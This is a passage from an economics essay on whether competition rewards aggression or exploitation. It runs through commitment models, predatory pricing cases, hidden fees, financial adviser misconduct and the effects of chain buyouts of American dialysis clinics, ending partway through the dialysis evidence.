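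The effect also fades as the number of firms grows. In the cement market, the extra value that owners want their managers to place on each tonne falls from $18 with two firms to about $8 with ten and less than $2 with fifty. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so its owners simply want it to maximise profit. This kind of departure from profit maximisation therefore matters mainly in industries with a few large firms.

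Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, extended the argument far beyond cement by proving that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of distortion raises the player's actual payoff. For example, if one works increases its output from 30 to 31 tonnes and its rival stays at 30, the first works loses only $1 a day, because small changes near the best output barely affect profit. But a rival that sees the change coming cuts its own output to 29.5 tonnes, and this cut raises the first works' profit by $15.50. If firms with higher profits spread at the expense of the rest, the population will not settle on pure profit maximisation.

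*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2006), a companion paper by the same three economists, finds that the process ends in particular markets with moderate goals, not the most extreme ones. Moderate optimists, who somewhat overrate the return on their own efforts, displace both realists and wild optimists. The population can settle at a moderate level of spite where each player's actions harm the other, as with the two cement works, and it settles at moderate altruism where their actions help each other. A ski lift and the hotel beside it would be an example of mutual help, because each brings the other customers.

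### Rivals have to see the commitment

All of this requires rivals to know what a firm is trying to do. If the owner of the first cement works secretly tells her manager to chase sales, the other works will go on making 30 tonnes, and she will earn less.

Heifetz and colleagues calculated how the result weakens as goals become harder to see. In their model of optimism, players recognise each other's type in only some encounters. Applied to the cement market, their formula gives the extra value per tonne that the population settles on.

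| Share of encounters in which rivals see each other's goals | Extra value placed on each tonne |
|---|---|
| All | $18.00 |
| Half | $9.47 |
| One in ten | $1.98 |
| None | $0 |

When firms can't see each other's goals at all, selection favours plain profit maximisers. Pretending to be aggressive doesn't help, because rivals would ignore a signal that anyone could send for free. If faking is possible but costly, every firm exaggerates its aggression.

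Michael Katz objected in 1991 that contracts between owners and managers are usually private, and that the two can secretly renegotiate them. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) reviews the replies. In some later models, even a hidden contract has some influence on rivals, and in one experiment commitment kept its value among experienced players even though they observed each other's moves imperfectly. Renegotiation remains a serious problem, because an owner who can change her manager's instructions once the rival has retreated has not committed to them.

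Ritz found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all told shareholders in 2004 that executives' pay depended partly on market share. American carmakers were in a long discount war at the time. In June 2005 General Motors was giving buyers an average of $7,032 off each vehicle, and several manufacturers were earning little or nothing. This fits the theory, but Ritz concedes that he selected his examples. It's also unclear from the filings whether the boards wanted to influence rivals or just thought that market share was a sign of good management.

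### Customers can gain from the fight

The rival cement works loses money because buyers are getting more cement at a lower price, whereas the garage that invents a fault in a driver's brakes profits by harming its customer. The table compares the outcomes so far and adds the case where the two cement works collude. The buyers' gain is the most that a buyer would have paid for each tonne minus the price she pays, added up over every tonne.

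| What the two works do | Tonnes | Price | Daily profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collude | 22.5 and 22.5 | $55.00 | $1,012.50 each | $1,013 |
| Both maximise profit | 30 and 30 | $40.00 | $900 each | $1,800 |
| One commits, the other retreats | 45 and 22.5 | $32.50 | $1,012.50 and $506.25 | $2,278 |
| Both commit | 36 and 36 | $28.00 | $648 each | $2,592 |
| One is spiteful, the other stays put | 45 and 30 | $25.00 | $675 and $450 | $2,813 |
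| Both maximise relative payoff | 45 and 45 | $10.00 | nothing | $4,050 |

When both owners commit to aggressive goals, buyers gain 44% more than from two profit maximisers, and their extra $792 exceeds the $504 the firms lose. Ritz finds that the buyers' extra gain falls to about 35% if managers are rewarded for market share instead of sales. Each manager then yields less to pressure from the other owner, so both owners have less reason to be aggressive.

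The model leaves out workers and neighbours, who may do worse when two firms have no money to spare. It also assumes that both firms remain in the market. If one of them closes, buyers who get cheap cement today may pay more later.

### Selling below cost

In predatory pricing, a firm sells below cost to drive out its competitors, then raises its price. Unlike spite, this is meant to increase the firm's own profit in the long run. The classic example is Standard Oil, the American refining company that the Supreme Court broke up in 1911. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, notes that predatory pricing was among the conduct the court condemned, and that for decades most people assumed the company had done it.

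McGee (1958) challenged both the logic and the history. The cement works illustrate his objection to the logic. Suppose the aggressor makes 63 tonnes a day and its rival makes 30, so the price is $7 and both lose $3 a tonne. The aggressor loses $189 a day and the rival only $90, because the aggressor sells more of the underpriced cement. The rival can also stop production and wait. To hold the price at $7, the aggressor must then supply all 93 tonnes itself, at a loss of $279 a day. Even if the rival goes bankrupt, someone can buy its kilns cheaply and start again. McGee argued that a firm which wants a monopoly would do better to buy its rivals, and that Standard Oil had mostly done so, according to the trial record.

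McGee's article was very influential, and economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago used it to argue that courts should stop worrying about low prices. Nicola Giocoli argues in *Predatory Pricing* (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2022) that discrediting the traditional story was a necessary part of their wider attack on American monopoly law. McGee's historical claims have held up less well. In *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (2007), Dalton and Esposito re-examined the same trial record and concluded that it contains considerable evidence of predatory pricing.

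In theory, whether a price war is worthwhile depends on whether the aggressor can recoup its losses. Each day of the war leaves it $1,089 worse off than sharing the market would, because it loses $189 and forgoes the $900 it would have earned. With the market to itself, it would make 45 tonnes a day, charge $55 and earn $2,025, which is $1,125 more than it earns by sharing. Each day of war therefore takes about one day of monopoly to repay, so the war is profitable only if the monopoly lasts about as long as the war or longer. A month-long war followed by ten years of monopoly would be very profitable. Since the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group* decision in 1993, American courts have required a plaintiff to show both that the price was below cost and that the defendant had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses.

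Buying the rival isn't clearly the better option either. An owner who expects to earn $900 a day forever won't sell for less than the value of those earnings, which leaves the buyer only $225 of the extra $1,125. An owner who has just lived through a price war, or watched someone else's, may accept much less. Malcolm Burns studied the American tobacco trust's purchases between 1891 and 1906 in *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors* (1986). He estimated that predation lowered the price the trust paid both for its alleged victims and for firms that sold out peacefully.

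### A reputation for fighting

A firm that faces many possible competitors has another way to recoup its losses. Suppose one cement company has a monopoly in each of 20 regions, and a newcomer considers entering each region in turn. Treat each entry as a contest that lasts a day. If the company shares the market, each side earns $900. If it fights, it loses $189 and the newcomer loses $90.

In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten set out an argument that the company should not fight the first newcomer, even though a fight might seem an obvious way to frighten off the other nineteen. In the last region the company has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market, and the last newcomer knows this and enters. A fight in the nineteenth region therefore can't deter anyone, so the company will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier region, so the company never fights.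 Selten called this the chain store paradox because he found the reasoning valid but did not believe that a real chain would behave that way.

Two 1982 papers, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by assuming that newcomers are slightly unsure what kind of company they face. They think there is a small chance that it is "tough", meaning it will fight every time, perhaps because its owner enjoys it. This gives an ordinary company a reason to fight in the early regions, because the first time it shares a market, it reveals that it is ordinary and everyone else enters. Newcomers understand this, so most of them stay away.

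In Kreps and Wilson's model, the first newcomer stays out if the probability that the company is tough is greater than

b^n

where n is the number of regions and b is what a newcomer gains if the company shares, divided by the sum of that gain and what it loses in a fight. Here b is 900/990, or about 0.91. With a single region, the newcomer would have to be 91% sure that the company was tough. With 20 regions, a suspicion of 15% is enough, and with 50 regions less than 1%.

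Being tough is another form of commitment, and an ordinary profit maximiser gains by imitating the tough company. If the imitation works, there are hardly any price wars, so their rarity is poor evidence that predation is unprofitable. Customers in regions without a price war pay $55 throughout and never get the cheap cement.

### Evidence from shipping and sugar

Fiona Scott Morton tested these ideas on British shipping in *Entry and Predation* (1997). Between 1879 and 1929, cartels of shipping lines controlled many of the routes from Britain. When a new line appeared on a route, the cartel either admitted it or started a price war. Scott Morton found that the cartels fought the weaker entrants, which were smaller, less experienced or less well financed, or arrived when trade was poor. In letters to each other, cartel members also said they intended to drive entrants out.

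This pattern suggests the cartels chose wars they could win quickly. It fits the theory that a firm with ample funds, perhaps from retained earnings, can outlast one that depends on impatient lenders. But the cartels weren't always so calculating. In a later study with the sociologist Joel Podolny, Scott Morton found they were also less likely to attack entrants whose owners had high social status.

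David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the American sugar trust in *Predation and Its Rate of Return* (2006). Sugar refiners' costs are unusually easy to estimate closely, because their main cost is raw sugar and a pound of refined sugar always takes about the same amount of it. This let the two economists compare costs with prices. The trust, formed in 1887, fought two price wars after new refiners entered, and Genesove and Mullin concluded that both were predatory.

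The first war ended in 1892, when the trust bought the Philadelphia refinery of its challenger, Claus Spreckels, and others in the city, giving it nearly all the country's refining capacity. The second began in 1898, after the coffee roasters Arbuckle Brothers moved into sugar. Arbuckle could draw on its profitable coffee business, and it was still refining sugar when the war ended in 1900. McGee was right that a price war is an expensive way to attack a rival that can afford to wait, but these cases contradict the stronger view that no sensible firm would start one.

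### China's food delivery war

China's food delivery companies fought a price war in 2025 that was far larger than either of these. Meituan led the market. The online retailer JD.com entered in February, and in July Alibaba, which already owned a delivery service, promised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in subsidies over a year. All three could spend money from their other businesses, and customers could sometimes get drinks and meals almost free. Meituan reported an adjusted loss of about 16 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025, compared with an adjusted profit of nearly 13 billion a year earlier. JD.com's and Alibaba's profits also fell sharply, but none of the three had left the market by the end of the year.

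So far this looks more like the case in which both cement works commit to aggressive goals than like successful predation. Customers paid less, and the companies lost money without getting rid of each other. But some of the cost fell on restaurant owners, who were outside the contest. They complained that the platforms made them pay for part of the discounts, and few could afford to leave a platform that brought in so many of their orders.

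The Chinese government treated the war as part of a wider problem it calls "involution", in which firms compete harder and harder for less and less return. Regulators summoned the companies in May and again in July. A revised competition law, in force since 15 October 2025, forbids platforms from making merchants sell below cost, and in January 2026 the government opened an investigation into competition in food delivery. The ban on forced below-cost sales addresses a clear case of platforms taking from merchants who have little choice. A general limit on discounts is harder to justify. If no company can drive out the others, such a limit mainly protects their profits at their customers' expense, much like an agreement between the two cement works to return to 30 tonnes.

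## When does exploiting customers pay better than serving them?

Buyers gained from the cement works' price war because they knew what they were buying. A driver who takes her car to a garage can see what new brake pads cost, but she can't easily tell whether she needs them.

Suppose the garage would make $120 by selling her pads she doesn't need. She normally comes in twice a year, the garage makes $40 on each honest visit, and she would keep coming for another five years. If she finds out, she will go elsewhere and the garage will lose $400 of future profit. Cheating her pays if

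gain from cheating > (chance of discovery × future profit lost) + expected fine

With no fines, a needless sale pays if the chance of discovery is below 30%. If one needless sale in twenty led to a $1,000 fine, the expected fine would be $50 and the threshold would fall to 17.5%. A tourist passing through town brings no future profit, so only the fine discourages the seller from exploiting her.

The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest where quality is hard to judge, people buy rarely and penalties are small. Competition can reduce this temptation by letting the driver go elsewhere. If the town had only one garage, she might have to go back to it even after finding out she was cheated. But competition can also increase the temptation by making honest work less profitable. If rival garages push the profit on an honest visit down from $40 to $10, her future business is worth only $100,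 and without a fine the garage gains by cheating her even if she is certain to find out.

### Hidden fees

A seller can also exploit inattentive customers without telling them anything false. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson showed why an honest competitor may fail to stop this by pointing out what the others are doing, even when advertising is free.

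Their main example is a hotel. In it, a room costs $100 a night to supply, and 60% of guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book. These guests pay $30 for extras that cost the hotel nothing. The other 40% expect the charges and spend $10 worth of money and trouble avoiding them, for example by taking a taxi instead of renting a car.

Each booking brings in an average of 0.6 × $30 = $18 in extras. Hotels compete for these bookings by cutting the advertised price until they make no profit, which happens at

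100 − 18 = $82

Now an honest hotel opens, charging $100 with free extras. The table shows what each kind of guest would pay.

| | Ordinary hotel | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive guest, expected cost | $82 | $100 |
| Inattentive guest, actual cost | $112 | $100 |
| Attentive guest, including the trouble of avoiding extras | $92 | $100 |

The inattentive guests compare $82 with $100 and mistakenly choose the ordinary hotel. The attentive guests are right to choose it too, so the honest hotel gets no guests.

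The honest hotel would gain no business by advertising the truth about its rivals' charges, because a guest who learns about the charges also learns to avoid them. She would keep staying at the ordinary hotel and pay $92 instead of $112, and the ordinary hotel would lose $30. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The ordinary hotels have no reason to educate guests either, and they can't turn away the attentive ones, who look like everyone else when they book.

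Hotels make no extra profit from hidden fees, because competition forces them to pass the whole $18 on to guests through lower room prices. The inattentive majority, who overpay by $12 each, therefore subsidise the attentive minority. A hotel charges the fees because it would have no guests if it didn't. The fees also waste an average of $4 per booking, because 40% of guests spend $10 avoiding something that costs nothing to provide.

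The trap depends on how easily attentive guests can avoid the fee. If avoiding it cost them $25 instead of $10, they would pay a total of $107 at the ordinary hotel and would switch to the honest one. In this example they stay only if avoiding the fee costs them less than $18. The trap also depends on the share of guests who are inattentive. If that share fell below a third, the subsidy would be worth less than $10 and hotels could win guests by advertising cheaper extras. A legal limit of $5 on the extras would have a similar effect, since nobody would bother to avoid them. The room price would rise to $95 and everyone would pay $100. Gabaix and Laibson think such limits often do more harm than good, though they note that Singapore restricts what hotels can add to the cost of international calls.

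Real customers are often as inattentive as the argument requires. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. In a British survey, about half of respondents had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. Bank customers do learn, and they pay fewer of these fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving and banks keep inventing fees, so Gabaix and Laibson expect each fee to fade while the practice continues.

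### Competition without greed

Akerlof and Shiller, in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), extend the argument to the whole economy. They use "phishing", a word borrowed from internet scams, for anything that gets people to act in the seller's interest and against their own. Strether (2015), in *Angling for Dollars*, quotes their comparison with supermarket checkouts. Shoppers join whichever queue looks shortest, so no queue stays short for long. Firms likewise always look for profits that nobody has taken yet, so if there is a profit to be made from a human weakness, some firm will soon make it. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium.

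One of their examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells large cinnamon rolls. They argue, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Phools and Their Money*, that if its founders hadn't thought of the idea, someone else would eventually have thought of a similar one.

The checkout comparison explains why somebody will try every profitable trick, but not how many tricks are profitable. It applies equally well to honest opportunities, including selling protection from tricks. The Econlib review compares phishing to the junk emails of the mid-1990s, which presumably kept coming because a few recipients bought something. Spam filters later dealt with much of that problem.

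Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes how competition can lead scrupulous owners to behave unethically. He assumes that owners value behaving ethically but will give up less income for it when they are poorer, just as they might spend less on holidays. For example, a shoemaker might sell 10,000 pairs a year and make $50,000 while employing only adults. Hiring children would save him $20,000, so he is giving up 29% of the $70,000 he could earn. If his rivals hire children and competition forces them to pass on the savings, the price of shoes might fall by $2 a pair. The shoemaker now earns $30,000 with adults or $50,000 with children. Employing only adults still costs him $20,000, but that is now 40% of what he could earn. If the price falls by another $3, he earns nothing unless he hires children.

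Shleifer also applies this reasoning to bribery, and distinguishes two kinds. When an importer pays an official to overlook a tariff, the bribe lowers his costs, so his competitors have to pay bribes too or lose customers. Neither the importer nor the official has a reason to report it. When an official demands a bribe for a permit the importer was entitled to, the importer's costs rise and he has a reason to complain. Competition among importers therefore spreads only the first kind, though both can spread if officials have to buy their jobs and recover the money through bribes.

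His other examples are the manipulation of reported profits, high executive pay and the commercial activities of universities. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, a company that exaggerated its earnings could raise money more cheaply and use its overpriced shares to buy other companies. Companies that reported honestly risked being taken over by those that didn't.

In most of Shleifer's cases the customer isn't the victim. Shoe buyers even gain, because child labour makes shoes cheaper. Nguyen (2026) makes a similar point about SHEIN in *Is competition always the hero?* The fast-fashion company reportedly had sales of over £2 billion in Britain in 2024, 32% more than the year before, despite widespread criticism of its labour and environmental record.

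Shleifer doubts that protests or appeals to conscience can do much where competition is intense. They might work on Nike, whose brand brings in enough profit to pay for better conduct, but not on a subcontractor with no profit to spare. He is more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes countries richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and for governments that enforce it. But the scrupulous shoemaker may go out of business before incomes rise enough to help.

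### When can a seller afford to be honest?

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) show that under certain conditions more competition has no effect on conduct, which challenges the idea that it generally makes conduct worse.

Suppose a woman sells food supplements, and buyers would pay $3 more a bottle if she exaggerated the benefits on the label. She dislikes misleading people and would give up as much as $4 a bottle to avoid it. If she keeps the label honest and charges $3 less than she otherwise would, she sells just as many bottles. Honesty therefore costs her $3 a bottle, so she keeps the label honest whether she has one rival or fifty. A seller who would give up only $2 a bottle exaggerates, also regardless of the number of rivals.

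With more competition, a seller loses more customers by labelling her bottles honestly if she leaves her price unchanged. But she also makes less profit on each bottle, so each lost customer matters less. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that these two effects cancel out if sellers can change their prices freely and if both their concern about harm and the cost of behaving well grow in proportion to what they sell.

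This conclusion differs from Shleifer's because the two accounts make different assumptions about the seller. The supplement seller would give up as much as $4 a bottle to stay honest, however little she earns, whereas the shoemaker will give up less for his scruples as he gets poorer. Shleifer's assumption suits a family business whose owner lives on its profits. Dewatripont and Tirole's is more plausible for a large company whose shareholders also own shares in many others, since one company's bad year barely changes their wealth.

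Even on its own assumptions, the result fails in two situations. The first is a market with fixed prices. If the state sets doctors' fees, a doctor can't attract patients by charging less, but she can by handing out sick notes or opioids more readily. More competition then makes doctors more lax, and so does a higher fee, because each patient brings in more money. The effect reverses if customers prefer ethical sellers, since good conduct is then the only way to compete.

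Exploiting customers can also pay better in a market where some sellers are more scrupulous than others and nobody can sell at a loss for long. Say a bottle of supplements costs $10 to make, and an honest seller has to charge $3 less than rivals who exaggerate on their labels. If the rivals charge $20, she can charge $17 and make $7 a bottle. If competition pushes their price down to $11, she has to charge $8 and loses $2 a bottle. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that as competition of this kind becomes intense, every seller's conduct converges on that of the least scrupulous profit-seeking seller. They call this a race to the ethical bottom. A single profit-seeking entrant can start this race in a market that previously had only not-for-profit organisations.

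There is some evidence of this in American health care. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, which found that as competition increased, not-for-profit hospitals tied their managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results.

The second exception is especially important here because market selection requires firms to differ. Where sellers' scruples differ and margins are thin, Dewatripont and Tirole's own analysis supports the pessimists. Ponthiere and Stevens (2025) make this objection in *The morality of markets. A critique*, where they argue that competitive pressure helps less ethical suppliers push out highly ethical ones. They add that markets transmit moral values imperfectly, so they supply too little good conduct even while ethical suppliers remain. Dewatripont and Tirole had already suggested shielding highly ethical suppliers from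 intense competition with profit-seekers, so the two sides differ mainly over how often the exception applies.

The race to the bottom also stops short of the worst possible conduct, because competition erodes only the sellers' own scruples. Even a seller who cares only about profit has reason to behave better if customers will pay more for honest labels, or if workers and investors will accept less money from an honest firm.

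*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models practices such as misselling and money laundering. It finds that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising in niches, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in the people who would have to carry it out.

### What honest firms gain

Honest firms may also have lower costs. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy* that most people want to leave work feeling that they have done something useful, or at least no harm. A firm that can credibly offer this finds it much easier to recruit and keep good staff. Frank thinks this is probably the most important way responsible firms offset what would otherwise be a serious cost disadvantage.

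If a garage with ten mechanics makes an extra $100,000 a year from needless repairs, but each mechanic wants another $12,000 a year to take part, the garage loses $20,000 a year on the scheme. Mechanics' pay demands can deter needless repairs even when customers are completely ignorant, because the mechanics know which brake pads were worn.

Frank also argues that being trusted can be profitable. Many valuable deals give one side a chance to cheat without getting caught, such as when a company hires a distant contractor whose work it can't inspect. The company won't hire a contractor known to maximise profit, because he can't credibly promise not to cheat. It will hire one whose honesty it can recognise, and he may earn more than the maximiser. Like the aggressiveness of the managers in the cement market, his honesty is a commitment that is profitable only if others can see it and tell it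 from an imitation.

*Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* finds that firms that match their employees' donations to charity have higher labour productivity and are more likely to appear on a list of the 100 best companies to work for. But firms that are already productive can more easily afford to be generous, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the matching.

Deceiving customers can also simply be a mistake. Nguyen describes how Boeing responded to a new Airbus by fitting larger engines to its old 737 design. The larger engines required new flight-control software, which Boeing did not adequately disclose to airlines or pilots, partly because one of the aircraft's attractions was that pilots would need little extra training. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the rest. Boeing's customers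 were expert buyers who made large repeat purchases, and the company had an enormous amount of future business to lose. These conditions made the deception very expensive but did not prevent it.

Frank's argument has a gap on the labour side too. Some mechanics don't mind selling needless brake pads. If enough mechanics would do it for an extra $2,000, the dishonest garage can hire them and leave the scrupulous ones to its honest rival. Both garages can then stay in business.

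### Financial advisers

Something like this seems to happen among American financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the records of about 1.2 million people registered as advisers between 2005 and 2015. The industry's regulator publishes 23 kinds of disclosure about advisers, not all of which indicate wrongdoing. Egan, Matvos and Seru counted only six as misconduct, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes settled in the customer's favour.

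About one adviser in thirteen had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The median settlement was $40,000, and settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year.

Firms punish misconduct. Almost half of the advisers who committed it had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, generally at a firm that paid less and employed more advisers with records of misconduct. Firms that hired more of these advisers were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct.

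Misconduct rates differed widely between firms, and the differences lasted. At the worst of the large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers whose executives had records were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct.

Competition doesn't drive out advisers who commit misconduct, even though anyone can look up their records. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and serve clients who don't know the records exist or can't interpret them, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed clients. Misconduct was more common at firms that advised ordinary savers than at firms that advised the wealthy clients whom regulators treat as more sophisticated. It was also more common in counties with many elderly or less educated people. Each year, 1.07% of advisers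 committed misconduct where both income and college education were below the national level, compared with 0.90% elsewhere.

That gap is small, and the county figures don't directly measure what any individual client knew. The records also include only the misconduct that was discovered. Clients who never check an adviser's record may be less likely to notice that he has cheated them, in which case the true gap is wider. The lower pay at the offending firms complicates the claim that predation is more profitable. It suggests that misconduct supports a particular kind of firm with a particular kind of client, and that advisers with a clean record can earn more elsewhere.

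### Does competition change how people behave?

Predatory firms could spread because competition makes people behave worse, or because it favours people who already behave badly. Laboratory experiments mainly test the first possibility. In a 2013 study by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, people could take money or give it up to save a mouse from being killed. More of them gave up the money when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs produced conflicting results. In one, by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, sellers chose between a harmless product and a cheaper one that harmed a third party, and more competition did not make participants less concerned about the harm.

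Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the question by running many experiments at once. They asked research teams to design an online experiment with competitive and non-competitive versions. They chose 50 of the 95 submissions at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed, with 18,123 participants in total and about 400 in each experiment.

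The teams measured morality in very different ways. In one experiment, researchers measured how much participants lied about the number of puzzles they had solved in five minutes. Participants received 10p for each puzzle they reported solving, and in the competitive version they earned another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another experiment, participants moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 people won £10. Everyone then divided 50p between themselves and a charity.

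Across all 45 experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the competitive version would behave worse than one from the other version about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results varied much more between experiments than chance would explain. Four found clear evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and one found clear evidence that it made behaviour better. The evidence of harm was weaker among the designs that the other teams had rated more highly. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment with a randomly chosen design could plausibly find anything from a worsening of 0.48 standard deviations to an improvement of 0.31. Any single study, including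 the mouse experiment, is therefore a poor guide to the general question.

These were also short online contests between strangers for small sums. Nobody had wages to pay, and people who lied about their puzzles didn't go on to make up a larger share of the participants. A market could become more dishonest without anyone changing their behaviour, if the least honest sellers grow fastest.

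## What happens when profit-driven chains buy out independent providers?

A profitable firm can also spread by buying other firms, even if it offers customers nothing better. These purchases help researchers study the effects of ownership, because when a chain buys a clinic, the owner changes while the town and most of the patients stay the same.

Researchers have closely studied such buyouts in American dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most patients go to a clinic three times a week, for three to four hours each visit. Over about three decades, the share of clinics that were independently owned fell from 86% to 21%, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance*. Among free-standing clinics alone, two companies, DaVita and Fresenius, ran 77% by 2019, and independents ran about 11%, according to Xia, Deng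 and colleagues' *Financial Ties, Market Structure, Commercial Prices, and Medical Director Compensation in Dialysis* (2025).

### How Medicare paid for dialysis

Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme, covers most people with kidney failure whatever their age. Until 2011, it paid clinics about $128 for each dialysis session and paid separately for every unit of the drugs they injected.

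The flat fee rewarded clinics for spending less on each session, for example by employing fewer nurses, and the drug payments rewarded them for injecting more drugs. The most important drug was Epogen, or EPO, which treats the anaemia that nearly all dialysis patients have. Too little EPO leaves patients exhausted, while too much raises their risk of heart attack and death.

Medicare paid about $10 for 1,000 units of EPO. An independent clinic kept about $1.18 of this after buying the drug, while a large chain kept about $2.15 because the manufacturer gave big buyers a discount. These amounts follow from the cost figures in Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues' 2019 draft of *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*. In the mid-2000s, EPO brought in up to a quarter of DaVita's revenue and up to 40% of its profit.

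Clinics could even profit from wasting drugs. Two iron drugs, Venofer and Ferrlecit, worked about equally well and earned nearly the same payment per milligram. But Venofer came in 100 mg vials and Ferrlecit in 62.5 mg vials. Staff had to throw away whatever remained in an open vial, but Medicare paid for the whole vial. A clinic that took 25 mg from each of four vials could therefore bill for 400 mg of Venofer but only 250 mg of Ferrlecit. One company accused of doing this paid $450 million to settle.

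### What changed when a chain took over

Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,200 purchases of independent clinics by chains over 12 years, covering nearly a million patients. They compared each clinic before and after its sale, and used clinics that weren't sold to account for trends affecting all clinics. They adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses, and in some comparisons followed the same patients through the change of owner. The table gives the main results, except those on drug doses.

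| Measure | Change after purchase |
|---|---|
| Patients per employee | up 11.9% |
| Patients per dialysis station | up 4.6% |
| Chance that a patient goes into hospital in a given month | up 6.1% |
| Share of new patients who survive (over periods from six months to two years) | down 1.3% to 3% |
| Share of new patients who receive a transplant or join the waiting list within a year | down 9.4% |
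| Share of patients whose treatment removes enough waste from the blood | up 2.5% |
| Medicare's payment per session | up 7.5% |

The chains also replaced nurses with technicians, who typically need only about a year of training. According to the 2019 draft, hospital stays for blood infections rose by about 10%. Staff can prevent many of these infections by cleaning the machines properly between patients, but that takes up to an hour, so busier and less-trained staff are a plausible cause. One-year survival also fell by 1.27 percentage points in the draft's estimates, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 new patients. New patients at the purchased clinics were, if anything, slightly healthier than before, so the true harm may be larger.

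EPO doses rose by 129% in the main estimate, but this figure probably exaggerates the change. The estimate uses logarithms and treats a dose of zero as one unit, so a patient who goes from nothing to 5,000 units counts as a 5,000-fold increase. The simple average rose by just under a third, from about 4,700 units a session to 6,200, though this comparison doesn't adjust for changes in medical practice over the period. Doses weren't rising before the sale, but they climbed for about six months afterwards and then levelled off. This timing makes it unlikely that the chains just happened to buy clinics that were about to use more.

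Profit before fixed costs such as rent rose by $16.81 a session, and EPO accounted for half of the increase. For a clinic with 68 patients who each come three times a week, the full increase would be about $178,000 a year.

### Why patients stayed

Each month, 98.4% of patients stayed at the same clinic, and they were no more likely to leave after a chain bought it. A third of local markets had only one clinic. In the others, sick people with low incomes had to travel further three times a week if they switched. They may also have found it hard to judge the quality of their care.

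Patients rarely leave a clinic, so competition puts little pressure on it. When chains bought clinics, only about a third of the local markets became more concentrated, and Eliason and colleagues found similar effects in the others. The effects were also similar in towns with a single clinic, where the chain took over an existing monopoly. The harm therefore seems to have come from the new owners' methods rather than from a loss of competition.

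This means many independent owners could have run their clinics the chains' way and didn't, partly because heavy dosing earned them only 55% as much per unit as the chains. Some may also have cared more about their patients, since kidney doctors ran many of these clinics. The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. Doses and the use of technicians rose more at clinics that had been non-profit than at those that had been for-profit, but most of the other effects were about the same at both.

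### How the chains displaced independents

A chain can displace independent clinics by buying them or by winning over their patients until the clinics close. *Trends in Dialysis Industry Consolidation After Medicare Payment Reform, 2006-2016* (Sloan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tracked 2,028 clinics that were independent or belonged to a chain of fewer than 20. Large chains bought 532 of them, and 204 closed.

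Purchases explain only part of the shift from small operators to large chains. Small operators' share of dialysis clinics fell from 29% in 2006 to 15% in 2016. If they had kept all 1,383 of their original clinics, their share would still have fallen to about 21%, because the total number of clinics grew by 42%. The number of Americans with kidney failure grew about as fast. Xia and colleagues found that the share of the population with no dialysis clinic in their local area fell from 29% in 2005 to 12% in 2019. Much of the large chains' growth therefore came from serving new patients, some of whom previously had no clinic nearby.

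A clinic owner who refuses to sell to a chain can carry on as before, unlike Shleifer's shoemaker, who had to hire children or lose his business. But if the clinic would earn $178,000 a year more under the chain, the chain can offer her more than the clinic is worth to anyone who would run it as she does. When she retires, a chain will probably outbid any buyer who shares her scruples.

### Conflicting evidence

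Erickson, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Hospitalization and Mortality Among Patients Initiating Dialysis*, studied 174,905 patients who started dialysis between 2001 and 2015. Death rates were falling almost everywhere, but after adjustment for patients' health, they fell less at independent clinics that chains bought (8.5%) than at nearby clinics that stayed independent (20.3%). Time in hospital also fell by 2.6 days per patient per year at the clinics that stayed independent, but did not fall at those that were sold.

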